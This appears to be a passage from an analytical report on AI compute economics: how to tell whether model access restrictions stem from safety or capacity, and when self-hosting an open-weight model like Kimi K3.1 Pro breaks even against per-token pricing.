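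The cost of serving a free user also depends on the time of day. At night, the user's request may fill a place in a batch that would otherwise be empty, which costs almost nothing. At the busiest hour, the same request may make a paying customer wait. A deployer can therefore afford to give free users generous access if it slows or blocks them at peak times.

Companies limit computing costs by restricting access to their most capable models. Anthropic included Fable 5 only in paid plans, and OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra out of its free and cheapest plans at release. So far, free tiers have mainly widened access to cheaper models.

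### Scarce computing or safety

When a company limits a release, outsiders may not know whether it is worried about misuse or short of processors. To widen access safely, the company would need better safeguards in the first case and more hardware in the second. Companies may also prefer to cite misuse, since caution sounds better than a failure to buy enough hardware.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights and launched together at the same price, $10 and $50 per million tokens, but only selected partners could use Mythos. Computing costs can't explain that restriction, so Anthropic's stated concern about misuse is a much more convincing explanation.

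The restrictions on the earlier Mythos Preview are harder to interpret. Anthropic said Fable 5 cost less than half as much, so Mythos Preview cost more than $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. A high price may reflect what a model costs to run, but it may also reflect what customers are willing to pay. Anthropic said it limited the preview for safety reasons, and its findings about the model's hacking ability support this. But if the model was expensive to run and Anthropic had too few processors, it would have had to limit access anyway.

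Whether users can pay to get past a restriction can help show why it exists. Pro subscribers could use Fable 5 in July by buying credits, which suggests that the restriction was due to cost or capacity. Mythos 5 was not available to the general public at any price, which suggests a safety reason. OpenAI's exclusion of free users from GPT-6 Astra could have either explanation, because it saves computing but also means users have payment records that the company can use to trace an attacker.

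How the company ends the restriction also helps show the reason for it. The reason was probably capacity if the company opens the model after adding data centres, or safety if it first introduces new classifiers or waits for outside tests. Restrictions that apply only to certain subjects are unlikely to be about capacity. For example, Fable 5's fallback model costs half as much, but fewer than 5% of sessions are affected, so using it could save Anthropic only around 2.5% if those sessions were of ordinary length.

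Rental prices show how scarce processors are in general. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius increased its hourly rates for four Nvidia processors by 17% to 21% from 1 October. This makes claims of a shortage more believable, but it doesn't show that any particular company is short of processors. The company's own records of how busy its machines were and how many requests it turned away would be better evidence. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check these records without publishing the details.

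### When self-hosting is cheaper

People who don't want a deployer to ration their use can run an open-weight model themselves, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable. Its 1.56 terabytes of weights fit on a single machine with eight B300 processors, which together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. Spheron, a company that rents out processors, says in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that eight of the slightly older B200s have about 25 GB too little memory.

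Enough memory doesn't guarantee adequate speed. Kimi K3, which is the same size, also fits on 32 H100s, but Spheron cites one such system that produced only 14 tokens a second across four users. Spheron rents 32 H100s for $70.40 an hour, so a million tokens would cost about $1,400 at that speed. Its H100s have faster connections than the ones in that test and should do somewhat better, but not enough to make this a sensible way to serve many people.

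A B300 machine is far more practical. Spheron measured K3.1 Pro at 2,073 output tokens a second while handling 64 requests at once. At the rent Spheron paid on 8 November, that works out to $6.65 per million output tokens. Spheron has an interest in making self-hosting look attractive, but it published its commands so others can repeat the test.

Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for the same model. Counting only output tokens, the number an hour at which self-hosting breaks even is the machine's hourly cost divided by $10, times one million. The table shows the result for eight B300s at three prices. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of owning one B300 at $2.26 an hour for a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a market rent of $10.85 an hour for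 28 November.

| Source of the eight processors | Cost per hour | Output tokens a day to break even | Share of measured capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, at a hyperscaler's costs | $18.08 | 43 million | 24% |
| Rented from Spheron, which can reclaim them without notice | $53.92 | 129 million | 72% |
| Rented at the late November market price | $86.80 | 208 million | 116% |

In the last row, the machine can't produce enough tokens to cover its rent. In the middle row, it must run at 72% of capacity day and night to do so. If each employee generated 100,000 output tokens a day, a company would need about 1,300 employees to cover the rent. A company whose staff work the same eight hours can use at most a third of the machine's daily capacity, so it would do better to rent only for those hours or pay by the token.

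Ownership looks much cheaper at a hyperscaler's costs, but few buyers have those costs. If a company owned one machine at those costs and employed an engineer at $200,000 a year to look after it, the salary would add about $23 an hour and raise the break-even point from 43 million tokens a day to 98 million, or 55% of capacity. The company would also need a second machine if it couldn't tolerate breakdowns.

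The calculation so far leaves out what customers pay for prompts. Moonshot AI's price list charges $2 per million input tokens, but only $0.20 for text it has recently processed. If a customer sends four input tokens for every output token, and three of the four are repeated from earlier requests, the hosted price is $12.60 per million output tokens. The break-even point at Spheron's rent then falls from 129 million output tokens a day to 103 million. The real break-even point may be higher, because the customer's own machine also has to process those prompts, and prompts longer than the ones Spheron used would slow its output.

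Self-hosters also compete with companies that have better equipment. Nvidia sells a rack that connects 72 GB300 processors so they can work as one large system. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, this rack served Kimi K3 for 69% to 78% less per token than B300s at the same speed. If hosting companies pass on those savings, the price a self-hoster has to beat will fall.

Privacy or research needs can justify a higher bill, but paying by the token is the better choice for most organisations that only want cheap answers.

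### Who can use open access

Anyone may download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only organisations with a large and steady workload can save money by running it continuously. Serving the public takes even more hardware. vLLM's recipe for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 recommends several machines for production traffic, and Spheron quotes Moonshot's advice to use 64 or more processors.

Many more people can afford short-term use. A university group without a suitable machine could rent eight B300s from Spheron for an eight-hour day for about $431, if they were available. That is enough to test the model or examine its internals, but the group would need someone who can set it up, and it could lose the machine halfway through an experiment. Some cloud companies also offer free credits, which help researchers with little money.

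A criminal group can rent the same machine. The rent of $431 a day will deter an amateur, but not a group that expects to steal much more. However, investigators can ask the rental company for payment records, which they couldn't do if the group owned the processors.

Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own processors, according to TechNode, so users in China will not have to rely on Nvidia's chips to run it. This makes open access more useful to people whom American export rules exclude, and makes restrictions on Nvidia's processors less effective at stopping them from running models.

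People who want to run a model at home usually have to use a smaller one. Solaiman and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 that runs on a personal computer. This version is far less capable than K3.1 Pro.

Most other people will use the large open models through a host and accept its prices and rules, though they can switch hosts and keep the same model.
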